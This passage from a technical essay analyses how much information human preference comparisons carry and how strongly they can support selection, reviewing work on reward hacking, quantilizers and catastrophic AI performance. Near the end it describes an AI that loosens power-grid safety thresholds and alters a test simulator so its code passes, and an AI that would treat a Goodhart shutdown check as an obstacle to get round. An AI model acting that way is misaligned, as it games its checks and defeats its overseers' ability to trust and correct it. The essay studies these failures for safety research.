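bits about her preference, where H(q) is the entropy of a yes or no with probability q. With q = 0.336, the share of flipped labels in one published experiment, a label carries 0.08 bits (0.05 nats). At that rate, 300,000 comparisons carry at most about 24,000 bits, or 3 kilobytes.

### Errors on close calls

The figure of 0.08 bits assumes that raters err equally often on every pair, but people err most when two answers are nearly equal. In the most favourable case, raters guess at random on 67.2% of the pairs and never err on the rest. Their overall error rate is still 33.6%, but each pair they always judge correctly supplies a full bit, so the average is 0.33 bits per pair and the total is 98,000 bits. The information per pair, 1 − H(q), is a convex function of the error rate q, so any other way of distributing the same errors gives an average between 0.08 and 0.33 bits, as long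 as raters never do worse than chance.

The extra bits help only a learner that can tell clear pairs from close ones. A learner that can't must treat every label as having the same 33.6% chance of being wrong, so each label gives it 0.08 bits about which answer is better. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, likewise found that the damage from wrong labels depends on the type of noise as well as its rate.

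### Estimates from how often raters agree

We can estimate q without knowing anyone's real preferences by asking for the same judgment twice. Two judgments of one pair agree if both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the agreement rate is a = (1 − q)² + q², which gives

(1 − 2q)² = 2a − 1.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a rate. Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This implies an error rate of 20% and 0.28 bits per label. If the error rate varies between pairs, the figure can be higher, but never above 2a − 1, or 0.36 bits, where a is the agreement rate. Because the sample is small, chance alone could have moved the estimate anywhere from about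 0.1 to 0.5 bits.

Errors were indeed more common on close calls. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". By the same formula, a "much better" label carries 0.38 bits and a "slightly better" label 0.13. The average over both kinds is still 0.28, so in this sample the concentration of errors adds almost nothing to the information per label.

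In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged the same 200 pairs of answers, each with one from a trained model and one reference answer, and agreed on 78% of them. That would imply 0.45 bits per label if both answers were equally likely to win. But the trained model won about 70% of the time, which made the labels partly predictable in advance and lowers the estimate to 0.33 bits.

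| Assumption | Bits per comparison | Bits in 300,000 comparisons, at most |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 300,000 |
| 33.6% errors, equally likely on every pair | 0.08 | 24,000 |
| 33.6% errors, all on toss-ups | 0.33 | 98,000 |
| Raters repeat their own choice 68% of the time | 0.28–0.36 | 83,000–108,000 |
| Two raters agree 78% of the time | 0.33 | 98,000 |

Raters who erred at random 33.6% of the time would give the same answer to a repeated comparison only 55% of the time, so 0.08 bits is probably too low for ordinary comparisons. A two-way choice cannot carry more than 1 bit, so the estimate of about 1 to 2 bits per comparison in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) is too high.

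Agreement rates measure only the errors that raters do not share, so these bits describe what the raters prefer, which may differ from true value. Two people may also disagree without either being wrong, because their tastes differ. Some raters may have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checking how often annotators are inconsistent to test whether their recorded preferences are valid.

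### What training can get out of the labels

Let R be the raters' preferences, Y the labels and W a model trained on the labels alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(R; W) ≤ I(R; Y).

No training method can produce a model that contains more information about the raters' preferences than the labels do. A larger network or a longer training run can only extract more of the information in the labels.

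A language model has usually read a great deal of text before it sees any labels, and the text contains information about what people like. If K is this prior knowledge, the limit becomes

I(R; W, K) ≤ I(R; K) + I(R; Y | K).

The last term is what the labels add for someone who already has the prior knowledge. A few labels can therefore be very useful if they only have to choose between possibilities that the model already understands. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, a language model read the labelled pairs, proposed criteria that might explain the choices, and scored answers on them. One run used 12 criteria, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, and combined them in a simple formula with a learned weight for each. The whole dataset of 291 clear preferences held perhaps 110 bits. The resulting formula predicted held-out participants' choices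 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the pairs directly. With an error rate of about 15% on clear preferences, even perfect predictions of what the participants wanted would match only about 85% of their labels.

The bits in a set of labels also overlap. A label gives the learner new information only if the learner could not have predicted it. If the learner already knows which answer a rater prefers, her label adds no information about her preference, because the only uncertainty left is whether she will make a mistake.

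Developers can therefore get more from each label by choosing the pairs well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters on choices made by a larger reward model that imitated people. After every 64 choices they updated both the language model and its reward model, and they used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which answers to compare next. Fewer than 20,000 choices gave the same performance as 200,000 choices between answers from the original model. They changed several parts of the training at once, so the choice of pairs accounts for only some of the gain. They extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion, which is far outside the range they tested.

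### Richer kinds of feedback

A rating on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Its main practical advantage is that it shows which judgments were close, but a developer who drops the close ones loses information. Of the 673 judgments that favoured one answer, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 rated "much better". By the estimates above, the 382 dropped labels held about 30% of the bits.

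*On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of label for images. A hard label names one class ("dog"), while a soft label gives a probability for every class ("probably a dog, possibly a wolf"). From either kind, a learner could read off statements of the form "x is closer to y than to z", each worth at most one bit. By the paper's count, ten images and ten classes yield 180 such statements with hard labels and 900 with soft ones.

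These counts overstate the information in bits, because many of the statements follow from one another. Ten hard labels with ten possible classes have 10¹⁰ possible combinations, so together they carry at most about 33 bits. The correction for noise also overstates the information. Sucholutsky and colleagues multiply the count by 1 − q, which leaves half of the statements when q = ½, although labels from coin tosses carry no information. The factor should be 1 − H(q), which is zero when q = ½.

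Experiments by Sucholutsky and colleagues show that richer labels do not always train better models. On ordinary photographs, cross-entropy (lower is better) was 0.46 when the labels spread probability over two classes and 0.76 when they spread it over all ten. On the least familiar images, labels covering four classes worked best. The researchers advise running a small pilot study to measure the cost and error rate of each kind of label before choosing one.

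For written feedback, we can bound the information by counting the possible messages. A critique that names one of 12 criteria and says which answer does better on it has 24 possible contents, so it carries at most 4.6 bits. An edit that replaces one word of a 200-word answer with one of 1,000 plausible alternatives carries at most 17.6 bits. Some of these bits may not reflect the person's preferences, because the same person might make a different edit tomorrow. Estimating how many do, as with comparisons, would require people to write their critiques or edits twice.

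A written principle, such as "do not agree with a user's mistakes", can settle a very large number of comparisons with few bits, but only if the model already knows what a mistake is and what counts as agreeing with one. In the inequality above, the principle is part of Y, and K supplies most of the information needed to apply it. A model that misunderstands the principle will misapply it in just as many comparisons.

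### Two proposed floors on error

Two papers argue that the limits of human judgment set a minimum error for any model that learns from it. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a channel with two stages. The target, which is what a person wants on some occasion, shapes an internal judgment, and the judgment shapes the label. By the data-processing inequality, the label carries no more information about the target than the narrower stage can transmit. Cao calls the average of this limit the capacity, C.

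The floor comes from Fano's inequality, a special case of the earlier limit on rare events, p ≤ (I + log 2)/log(1/β). Suppose there are N equally likely targets, each with its own right action. A learner with no information picks the right action with probability β = 1/N, so a learner with C nats picks it with probability at most (C + log 2)/log N. If every wrong action costs at least Δ, the average loss is at least

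Δ(1 − (C + log 2)/log N).

With one bit of feedback and 1,024 targets, the floor is 80% of Δ. The formula does not include the number of training labels, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot reduce the error below the floor.

This conclusion assumes that Cao's learner makes each decision from a single label about a new target, so labels about other targets cannot help. That fits an assistant guessing what a stranger wants from one click, but not the training of reward models, where raters' preferences stay much the same from one comparison to the next. M labels can then carry up to MC nats about those preferences, and with MC in place of C, the floor falls as M grows. At 0.28 bits per label, 33 labels are enough to bring the floor for 1,024 possible preferences to zero.

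The floor also holds only if the context reveals nothing about the target, though a user's prompt usually reveals a lot. And the floor can be no higher than the loss from the smallest possible mistake. Two rankings of ten answers can differ in just one of 45 pairs, which makes Δ 2.2% and the floor for one bit of feedback 2.0%, far below the 50% of pairs that a random ranking gets wrong on average.

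Cao links this floor to generalization through the kind of bound that Xu and Raginsky proved. If each label contributes at most C nats to the trained model, M labels contribute at most MC. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average gap between the loss on new data and the training loss is then at most √(MC/(2M)) = √(C/2). At one bit per label, this limit is 0.59 however many labels there are, because it must hold even for a model that memorizes every label. Cao's full bound is looser still, since it adds terms for the context and for anything else the model picks up from the data.

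Cao also suggests that once a model has learned the useful signal, further optimization fits quirks of the feedback, and that this may explain sycophancy. The paper reports no experiments testing this. Errors that raters share would produce sycophancy even if every label carried a full bit.

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, divides the loss in human supervision into three parts:

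- annotation noise, the random error in labels;
- preference distortion, which corresponds to systematic error;
- compression, where people give the same label to answers that differ in a way that matters.

His compression result is the soundest, because more labels of the same kind cannot separate answers that people cannot tell apart. Noise averages out as data grows, so it should not be part of a floor that is supposed to hold even with unlimited data.

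His main theorem assumes most of its conclusion. One assumption is that the model that best fits the human labels is worse, by some positive amount, than the best possible model. The theorem states that a learner that fits the labels perfectly is worse by at least that amount.

He also gives versions of the floor in six branches of theory, and two of them contain errors. The version for reinforcement learning from human feedback states that if a bias differs between policies, the policy people like best is worse than the truly best one. But if two policies are worth 1 and 0, and people overrate only the second, by 0.5, they still prefer the better policy. The information-theoretic version limits the accuracy of a model's answers by the information its parameters contain about them, but it ignores the information in the question. Suppose each question gives two numbers, the right answer is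 always their sum or always their product, and one bit of feedback reveals which. The learner can then answer every question correctly, although the answers contain many more bits than the feedback.

The experiments do not establish a floor either. Reward models trained on 1,000 human comparisons predicted people's choices between two answers 40 to 44% of the time, and adding a language model's scores raised this to between 44 and 47%, still below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Missing information cannot reduce accuracy below 50%, so a fault in the training or the evaluation is a more likely explanation. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 70% to 100% as a second signal replaced the human one, but that signal was whether the answer was correct, which is also what the test measured.

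Both papers are preprints, and neither appears to have passed peer review. In a reviewed paper presented at the AAAI conference, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) proves a different kind of limit. With a large space of tasks and a finite number of samples, some reward hacking is inevitable because the samples systematically miss rare situations with high losses. This limit concerns which situations the feedback covers, not how much information a single judgment can carry. Nayebi concludes that oversight should focus on the cases that matter most for safety instead of covering all cases evenly.

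## How much selection can a given number of human comparisons support?

Each label in a preference dataset reflects the rater's preference and any mistake she made, and a reward model that fits the labels closely learns both. Fitting the mistakes can make the model's average error lower on the M labels it learned from than on fresh ones, but by at most σ√(2I/M), a bound due to Xu and Raginsky.

If training absorbs every one-bit label completely, then I = M log 2, and M cancels:

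σ√(2 log 2) ≈ 1.18σ.

For right-or-wrong predictions, where σ is ½, this is the limit of 0.59 in Cao's argument, whatever the number of labels.

A useful guarantee therefore requires a model that takes in only a small part of the information in its labels. To hold the average gap to 0.1σ (5 percentage points for right-or-wrong predictions), I/M can be at most 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits per label. For 300,000 labels, that is 1,500 nats, or about 270 bytes. A reward model that only weights fixed features stays within this total, by the limit based on VC dimension, if it has at most about 178 features. Networks with hundreds of millions of trainable parameters have no such limit.

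The budget covers only what the model learns about the raters' mistakes. Their settled preferences would reappear in a fresh set of labels, so learning them uses none of the budget. If raters err on 20% of pairs, each label holds 0.72 bits (0.50 nats) of noise, and the ceiling for a model that memorizes every label is 1.0σ. If they err on only 0.06% of pairs, the ceiling is 0.1σ, and the model can safely memorize every label.

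The guarantee also concerns only the pairs that people compared. Suppose raters never err and the model memorizes 300,000 pairs without learning anything general. The labels contain no noise, so the ceiling is zero, and fresh labels on the same pairs would match the model perfectly. On new pairs, the model can only guess. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both work on new answers, so a limit on label noise does not determine how hard a developer can select.

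### Can one bit of feedback buy more than one bit of selection?

An action that cuts the possible outcomes in half performs one bit of optimization. If each bit of feedback allowed at most one bit of optimization, M comparisons could support at most M bits of selection. John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, conjectured a rule of this kind, that observing k bits can add at most k bits of optimization. In his set-up, someone receives a random goal, makes an observation and acts. The bits of optimization are the information the outcome then gives about the goal.

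A light with two switches fits the conjecture. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. A person sets one switch, and a coin toss sets the other, which is in the next room. If she can't see the other switch, the light has a 50% chance of being on however she sets hers. Seeing it gives her one bit of information and lets her choose whether the light is on, which is one bit of optimization.

Wentworth found a counterexample to the rule that uses a password. A computer passes on a million-bit message if the sender first types the right 20-bit password, and otherwise outputs zeros. A sender who guesses the password is right about once in a million tries, so her messages carry just under one bit on average. A sender who has seen the password gets all million bits through, so 20 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of optimization. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*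 (dr s, 2023) answers Wentworth's question with "arbitrarily many", because the message can be any length.

The password is so useful because the lock already exists and the sender knows how it works. A preference label can be just as useful if it settles which of two well-understood goals a person has.

A different measure of optimization does obey a one-for-one rule. *Do-Divergence* compares the outcomes of someone who acts on an observation with the outcomes she would get by taking the same actions, equally often, without looking. The KL divergence of the outcome distribution with looking from the one without is at most the mutual information between her actions and her observations. The proof resembles the one with the clerk's two records. The two situations differ only in whether her actions depend on her observations. The mutual information measures that difference, and the process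 that turns actions and observations into outcomes cannot enlarge it.

The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door to gather all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box. If the demon operated the door blindly, all n molecules would end up on that side with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. The KL divergence is therefore n bits, so the demon needs at least n bits of information about the molecules.

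For the password, the divergence is 20 bits, because a sender who has seen the password is about a million times as likely to send it as one who guesses blindly. The average gain in the message's value is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes how that value varies when the sender guesses blindly. Suppose the password opens a safe containing an amount V. A blind guess wins V about once in a million tries, which gives a standard deviation of only 0.001V, but the sub-Gaussian parameter is 0.19V because it must account for the rare win. With 20 bits (13.9 nats), the ceiling is almost exactly V. A few bits can therefore allow a large gain if blind guessing has a small chance of winning a large prize.

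### Information and entropy

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains an older theorem of this kind, which Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. They measured optimization by the fall in entropy from a starting state X to a final state Y, and showed that for a person or device that takes action A,

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ Δ + I(X; A),

where Δ is the largest fall that any blind strategy achieves from any distribution of starting states.

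The post illustrates this with a game. A computer picks a 5-bit string at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the computer's string can lower the entropy of the output from 5 bits to only 4.94. A player who sees the first four bits and guesses the last is right half the time, which lowers the entropy to 2.83 bits.

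*Proof Explained* explains the proof by grouping the rounds by the string the player enters. Within each group, she does exactly what a blind player who always enters that string would do, except that the computer's string now comes from a narrower range. The entropy therefore falls by at most Δ from this narrower starting point. The narrowing itself lowers the entropy by the mutual information I(X; A), averaged over all the strings she enters. Adding the two reductions gives the theorem.

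In the game, Δ is 1 bit, which a blind player reaches if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. The four-bit player's reduction is 2.17 bits, so by the theorem she used at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits. She actually used 4.

The theorem can also fail to show that any information was used. *Goal-directed optimisation requires information* gives the example of someone who must go out dressed for the weather. Staying at home every day makes the outcome certain without any knowledge of the weather, so Δ is large, and the theorem doesn't show that a person who always takes an umbrella on the right days used any information. The post instead measures how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal, and proves that doing better than a blind strategy on this measure requires mutual information, up to a correction term. In the simplest version, the chance of rain is 50%, and the person is dressed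 suitably 99% of the time, compared with 50% if she ignored the weather. The KL divergence between these two outcome distributions is 0.92 bits, so by the rule in *Do-Divergence* her choice contains at least 0.92 bits about the weather.

Counting the bits in preference labels gives a valid upper limit on the gain from selection, but the limit is far too high. M comparisons carry at most M log 2 nats. If the true values of a model's answers are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, the average gain from selection is then at most τ√(2M log 2). For 300,000 comparisons this is 645τ, a larger gain than anyone would find in practice.

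### A ceiling set by the answers people have seen

Aouad and colleagues derived a much lower ceiling. Their model contains a large stock of possible answers whose true values are independent and normal, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p, independently of the others. People compare M pairs, which someone picks without knowing the answers' values or which prompt will come next. A selection rule then sees the labels and the prompt, and chooses an admissible answer. Its KL divergence from a base policy that ignores value is at most K on average. Whatever the rule, its average gain in true value over the base policy is at most

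τ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part of this ceiling that involves K is the limit τ√(2KL) on the real gain from best-of-n, and it again follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The rule changes only how the answer is picked, so the distribution of the complete record of values, labels and choices under the rule has a KL divergence of at most K from its distribution under the base policy.

The half that involves M depends on how many answers people have seen. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one outside the pairs gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the average of Z, the highest value above μ among the admissible answers in the pairs, or zero if none is above μ. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(v − μ)) over those answers, so its average is at most

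1 + 2pM exp(t²τ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(t²τ²/2).

By Jensen's inequality, exp(tE[Z]) is at most the average of exp(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tτ²/2. Choosing t to minimize the right side gives E[Z] ≤ τ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This half of the proof doesn't use the fact that a label is a single bit, so it would hold even if raters reported the exact value of every answer they saw. The upper bound is low because raters see at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M normal values is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

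| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8τ | 1.3τ |
| 300,000 | 5.2τ | 3.6τ |
| 300 million | 6.4τ | 5.2τ |

With p = 1, doubling the ceiling for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues also showed how to come within a constant factor of the ceiling. Their method fixes √(2M) answers and has people compare every pair once, which gives a complete ranking. When a prompt arrives, the method randomly draws about exp(K) of the ranked answers that are admissible for that prompt and takes the highest. With 300,000 comparisons, it ranks 774 answers, and the gain is about 3.2τ if p = 1 and K is large enough. When raters make Bradley–Terry errors, the method ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it won, and the loss from misranking approaches zero as M grows.

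Since √(2M) replaces 2M inside the logarithm, the method's gain is smaller than the ceiling by a factor of about √2 for large M. Choosing pairs based on earlier results would narrow the gap. A standard sorting procedure ranks more than 20,000 answers with 300,000 comparisons, and the best of them averages about 4.0τ. The theorem doesn't cover pairs chosen this way, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

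### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote in response to 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, with 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts.

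They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to pick the best of n, for n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats of KL divergence). For each M, they recorded the highest average gold reward that any n reached. They fitted curves a + b·f(M) to ten such points per setting and compared R², the share of the variation that a curve explains. The table shows four of the ten settings. In the last one, they reweighted the 8,192 answers with exponential tilting instead of taking the best of n.

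| Proxy, labels, method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the gold model's ranking. R² for √(log M) was 0.947 to 0.963 with these labels and 0.970 to 0.992 with clean ones. The range of 97 to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the clean labels.

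Gains clearly don't grow in proportion to M or to its square root. The evidence that they grow as √(log M) rather than log M is much weaker. The difference in fit was statistically significant for the two larger proxies with clean labels. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, it was not significant in any setting, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a straight-line function of log M matches √(log M) to within about 2% of its total rise, so small measurement errors can hide the difference.

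Distinguishing √(log M) from log M would take far more data. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million, √(log M) predicts a further gain equal to 85% of the gain between 600 and 300,000, while log M predicts 111%. Under both, gains grow slowly with more labels. The fits also leave a and b free, whereas the theory allows no arbitrary constant a, so they test the shape of the curve but not its height.

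Experiments with human labels show similarly slow returns. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1%, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8%. These returns are logarithmic, but they are in accuracy rather than in the gain from selection.

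Logarithmic formulas break down when there are few comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They also found that training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. This would be expected if the information in the labels were the limit.

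The kind of comparisons matters too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the benefit of more comparisons differed between datasets. On a broad set of tests, 10,000 examples or a tenth of a dataset could be enough, and the choice of dataset may matter more than its size. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, M and the variety of prompts increased together, so part of the gain may come from covering more topics.

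### What the model leaves out

In the theory, the label on one answer gives no information about answers outside the comparisons, but developers train reward models to generalize to new answers. The experiment used 128 new test prompts, whose answers neither people nor gold models had compared. Taken literally, the theory sets p to zero here and predicts no gain, but the experiment did find gains. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, but they do not show how to measure it.

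If values depend on shared features, the gain can exceed the ceiling. Suppose a person either always prefers longer answers or always prefers shorter ones, and that lengths are normally distributed. One comparison between answers of different lengths reveals which she prefers. A developer can then pick the longest or shortest of a million answers, which gains about 4.9τ, while the ceiling for one comparison is at most 1.5τ. The label works like the password because the developer already knows that only length matters.

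The theory also assumes that the labels reflect true value apart from random mistakes, so it does not cover errors that raters share, such as favoring flattering answers.

In the theory, too much optimization does no harm. The lower bound uses an ideal proxy, which is each answer's expected true value given all the labels. When the average of this proxy rises, average true value rises by the same amount, so the gain levels off once K exceeds about log(pM) and never falls. Reward models from ordinary maximum-likelihood training are not ideal proxies, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues the gold reward rose and then fell.

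Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K close to log(pM) and warn that a larger K risks over-optimization. Their theorem supports the claim that a larger K is useless, but it doesn't establish the risk. Following the recommendation also requires knowing p. With M = 300,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 13.3 nats if p = 1 and 6.4 nats if p = 1/1,000. Best-of-n would need about 1.6 million samples to reach 13.3 nats and about 1,600 to reach 6.4.

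The experiment avoids the problem by choosing the best n afterwards, using gold scores on the same 128 prompts from which it reports the gain. This measures how high the peak is, but a developer with only human labels would still have to find the n that reaches it. The measured peak is also slightly too high on average, because it is the largest of several noisy measurements.

### Letting the proxy's error set the strength of selection

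Another approach is to measure the proxy's error on ordinary outputs and limit selection accordingly. Jeremy Gillen proposed this in January 2023 for an AI that chooses among plans. He starts from the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction q of plans instead of taking the best one. A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection, so the average of any quantity that is never negative, such as the size of the proxy's error, rises by at most a factor of 1/q.

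Suppose that proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1 over ordinary plans, and that the proxy's error averages at most k in size. In the worst case, all the error lies in the top share q, where it averages k/q. The average true value of the chosen plan is then at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

The first two terms are the average proxy score of the top share. The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k). If k is 0.01, the best q is 14%, or 2.8 bits of selection, and the guarantee is 0.86. If k is 0.0001, the best q is 1.4%, or 6.1 bits, and the guarantee is 0.986. Selecting harder raises the average proxy score but lowers the guarantee.

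This guarantee also limits how much selection M comparisons can support. If the proxy's average error shrinks as 1/√M, as the error of a well-specified reward model does, then the best q shrinks as M to the power −¼. The KL divergence of the selection, log(1/q), then grows as ¼ log M, so each doubling of the comparisons supports another quarter of a bit. Aouad and colleagues' budget also grows as log M, but four times as fast, because they assume that errors come only from having seen too few answers, while the worst case here includes any pattern of errors with the given average. If raters share a bias that keeps k at 0.01 or above, no number of comparisons supports more than 2.8 bits of selection under this guarantee.

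Gillen credits Jessica Taylor with an earlier proof for a limit on the average error. In his version, the proxy is a learned distribution over possible utility functions, and its error is measured by how little probability it gives to the true function, averaged over ordinary plans. A generalization bound caps this error. His rule for choosing plans considers every utility function still consistent with the cap after selection, and picks the distribution of plans that does best under the worst of them. In his simulations, the rule sometimes avoided the plans with the highest estimated value because those estimates were too uncertain.

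The cap can come from labels not used in training, or from theory. Theoretical caps are often loose. Gillen cites one that limits a handwritten-digit classifier's error to about 16%, when the actual error is about 1.8%. In the example above, a value of k nine times too high makes the best q three times too large, which wastes about 1.6 bits of selection. Gillen acknowledges that a developer under competitive pressure would be tempted to ignore such a limit. He has since said that most of what he wrote before mid-2023 no longer represents his views on how difficult alignment is.

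His later proposal, *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, borrows the held-out test from machine learning more directly. The designer describes the goal in several overlapping ways and holds some of them back. If asked for coffee, the AI might plan for hot coffee on the desk within five minutes. The held-back descriptions might include that the house stays quiet, energy use stays normal and the coffee comes from the cupboard. If the finished plan fails any of these, it has probably exploited a gap in the stated goal, and the AI shuts down.

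The check becomes less reliable with reuse, as a test set does. If an exploitative plan has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a designer who rewrites the goal up to ten times until something passes has up to a 40% chance of letting a bad plan through. A more serious flaw, which Gillen points out, is that an AI that knows about the check will treat it as an obstacle and look for a plan that satisfies it. He tries to remove that motive by making the AI want the stated goal only if the goal is correctly specified, and otherwise want to shut down, so that it has a reason to run the check honestly. He concedes that specifying this condition in an advanced AI's model of the world could be very difficult.

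## How much must a proxy contain to be safe under unlimited optimization?

The guarantees for best-of-n sampling, pessimism and quantilizers all limit how far selection can move the outcome. If a very capable AI system pursues its objective without such a limit, its safety depends on the objective alone. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines an AI's performance as detrimental if things turn out worse than they would have without it. How catastrophic it is depends on how far the AI undoes what made the world good for people. In March 2026, the same researchers proved a lower bound on the information an objective must contain to avoid such results.

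One of their examples is an AI that writes power grid software to reduce outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so the AI loosens the thresholds. Its code must also pass tests in a simulator, so it changes the simulator. A designer can forbid both tricks once she knows about them, but she cannot list every trick in advance.

### The theorem

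In the model, each outcome o is a whole course of events, with a true value v(o) of at most 1 and a proxy score s(o). A designer writes the proxy before she knows which outcomes the AI will be able to bring about. The AI then learns exactly what each of its possible policies (ways of acting) leads to, and follows the one with the highest average proxy score.

Let V₀ be the average true value of the best uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without knowing the AI's environment or the designer's preferences. Let V₁ be the average true value achieved by an AI that knows its environment perfectly and maximizes an uninformed reward, which is a proxy that contains no information about true value. The theorem matters in worlds where V₁ is much lower than V₀. People have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so simple or random behaviour usually does little harm, but competent pursuit of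 an unrelated goal can undo those arrangements.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about. Let a be the highest expected attainability of any outcome, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. If the AI's average true value is to reach a safety threshold V†, somewhere between V₁ and V₀, then

I(v; s) ≥ KL(V† ‖ V₁ + σ₁/2)/a,

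where σ₁ is the standard deviation of true value under the uninformed reward. KL(p‖q) here is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities p and q, and V† must be at least V₁ + σ₁/2. If true values are never negative, V₁ can replace V₁ + σ₁/2.

I(v; s) measures how much the whole proxy reveals about true value. The theorem sets a minimum for it, whereas information usage is safer when small.

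Suppose V† is 0.5, the second argument of the KL term is 0.01 and a is one in a million. The KL term is then 1.61 nats (2.33 bits), and the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits about true value, or about 290 kilobytes. Each label supplies an estimated 0.28 bits, based on repeated judgments, so people would have to make more than 8 million comparisons. The table shows how the requirement changes for V† = 0.5.

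| V₁ + σ₁/2 | KL term | Bits needed if a = 1 | Bits needed if a = 1/1,000 | Bits needed if a = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 bits | 0.13 | 126 | 126,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 2.3 | 2,300 | 2.3 million |
| One in a trillion | 18.9 bits | 19 | 19,000 | 19 million |

Attainability affects the requirement far more than the rarity of safe outcomes does. Making outcomes a thousand times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a thousand, while making safe outcomes ten billion times rarer multiplies it by eight.

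### Why unattainable outcomes multiply the bits

The researchers first prove a simple case. Each outcome is safe (worth 1) with probability 1% and otherwise unsafe (worth 0). Each is also attainable with probability one in a million, independently of everything else. The same probabilities arise if each outcome gets a random label from 1 to 1,000,000 and a lottery draws one label after the designer has written the proxy. Only the outcomes with that label are attainable.

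If the lottery draws label 17, the AI brings about the outcome with the highest proxy score among those labelled 17. The proxy therefore determines a top-scoring outcome for each of the million labels, and the designer cannot know which label will be drawn. For the AI to reach a safe outcome half of the time, half of these top-scoring outcomes must be safe on average.

A favourite chosen without any information about true value is safe 1% of the time. By the data-processing inequality, raising this probability to q takes at least KL(q‖0.01) nats of information about the outcomes with the favourite's label. True values under different labels are independent, so these minimums add up. KL is convex in q, so for a given average the total is smallest when every favourite has the same chance of being safe. For an average of 0.5 across a million labels, the total is therefore at least a million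 times KL(0.5‖0.01) nats, or about 2.3 million bits.

The general proof uses a ranked list instead of labels. The AI's average probability of reaching any single outcome is at most one in a million, so in the best case it spreads its choice evenly over the million outcomes with the highest proxy scores. Those outcomes must then have an average true value of at least 0.5. In effect, the proxy has to contain a plan for every situation the AI may face.

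In the simple case, the bound is close to the number of bits a designer would need. She could list 683,000 safe outcomes. Because one outcome in 100 is safe, identifying the next safe one in an agreed order takes about 8.1 bits, so the list takes 5.5 million bits. At least one listed outcome is attainable 49.5% of the time. Otherwise the AI ends up with an unlisted outcome, which is safe about 1% of the time, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 50%.

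### How much depends on independent values

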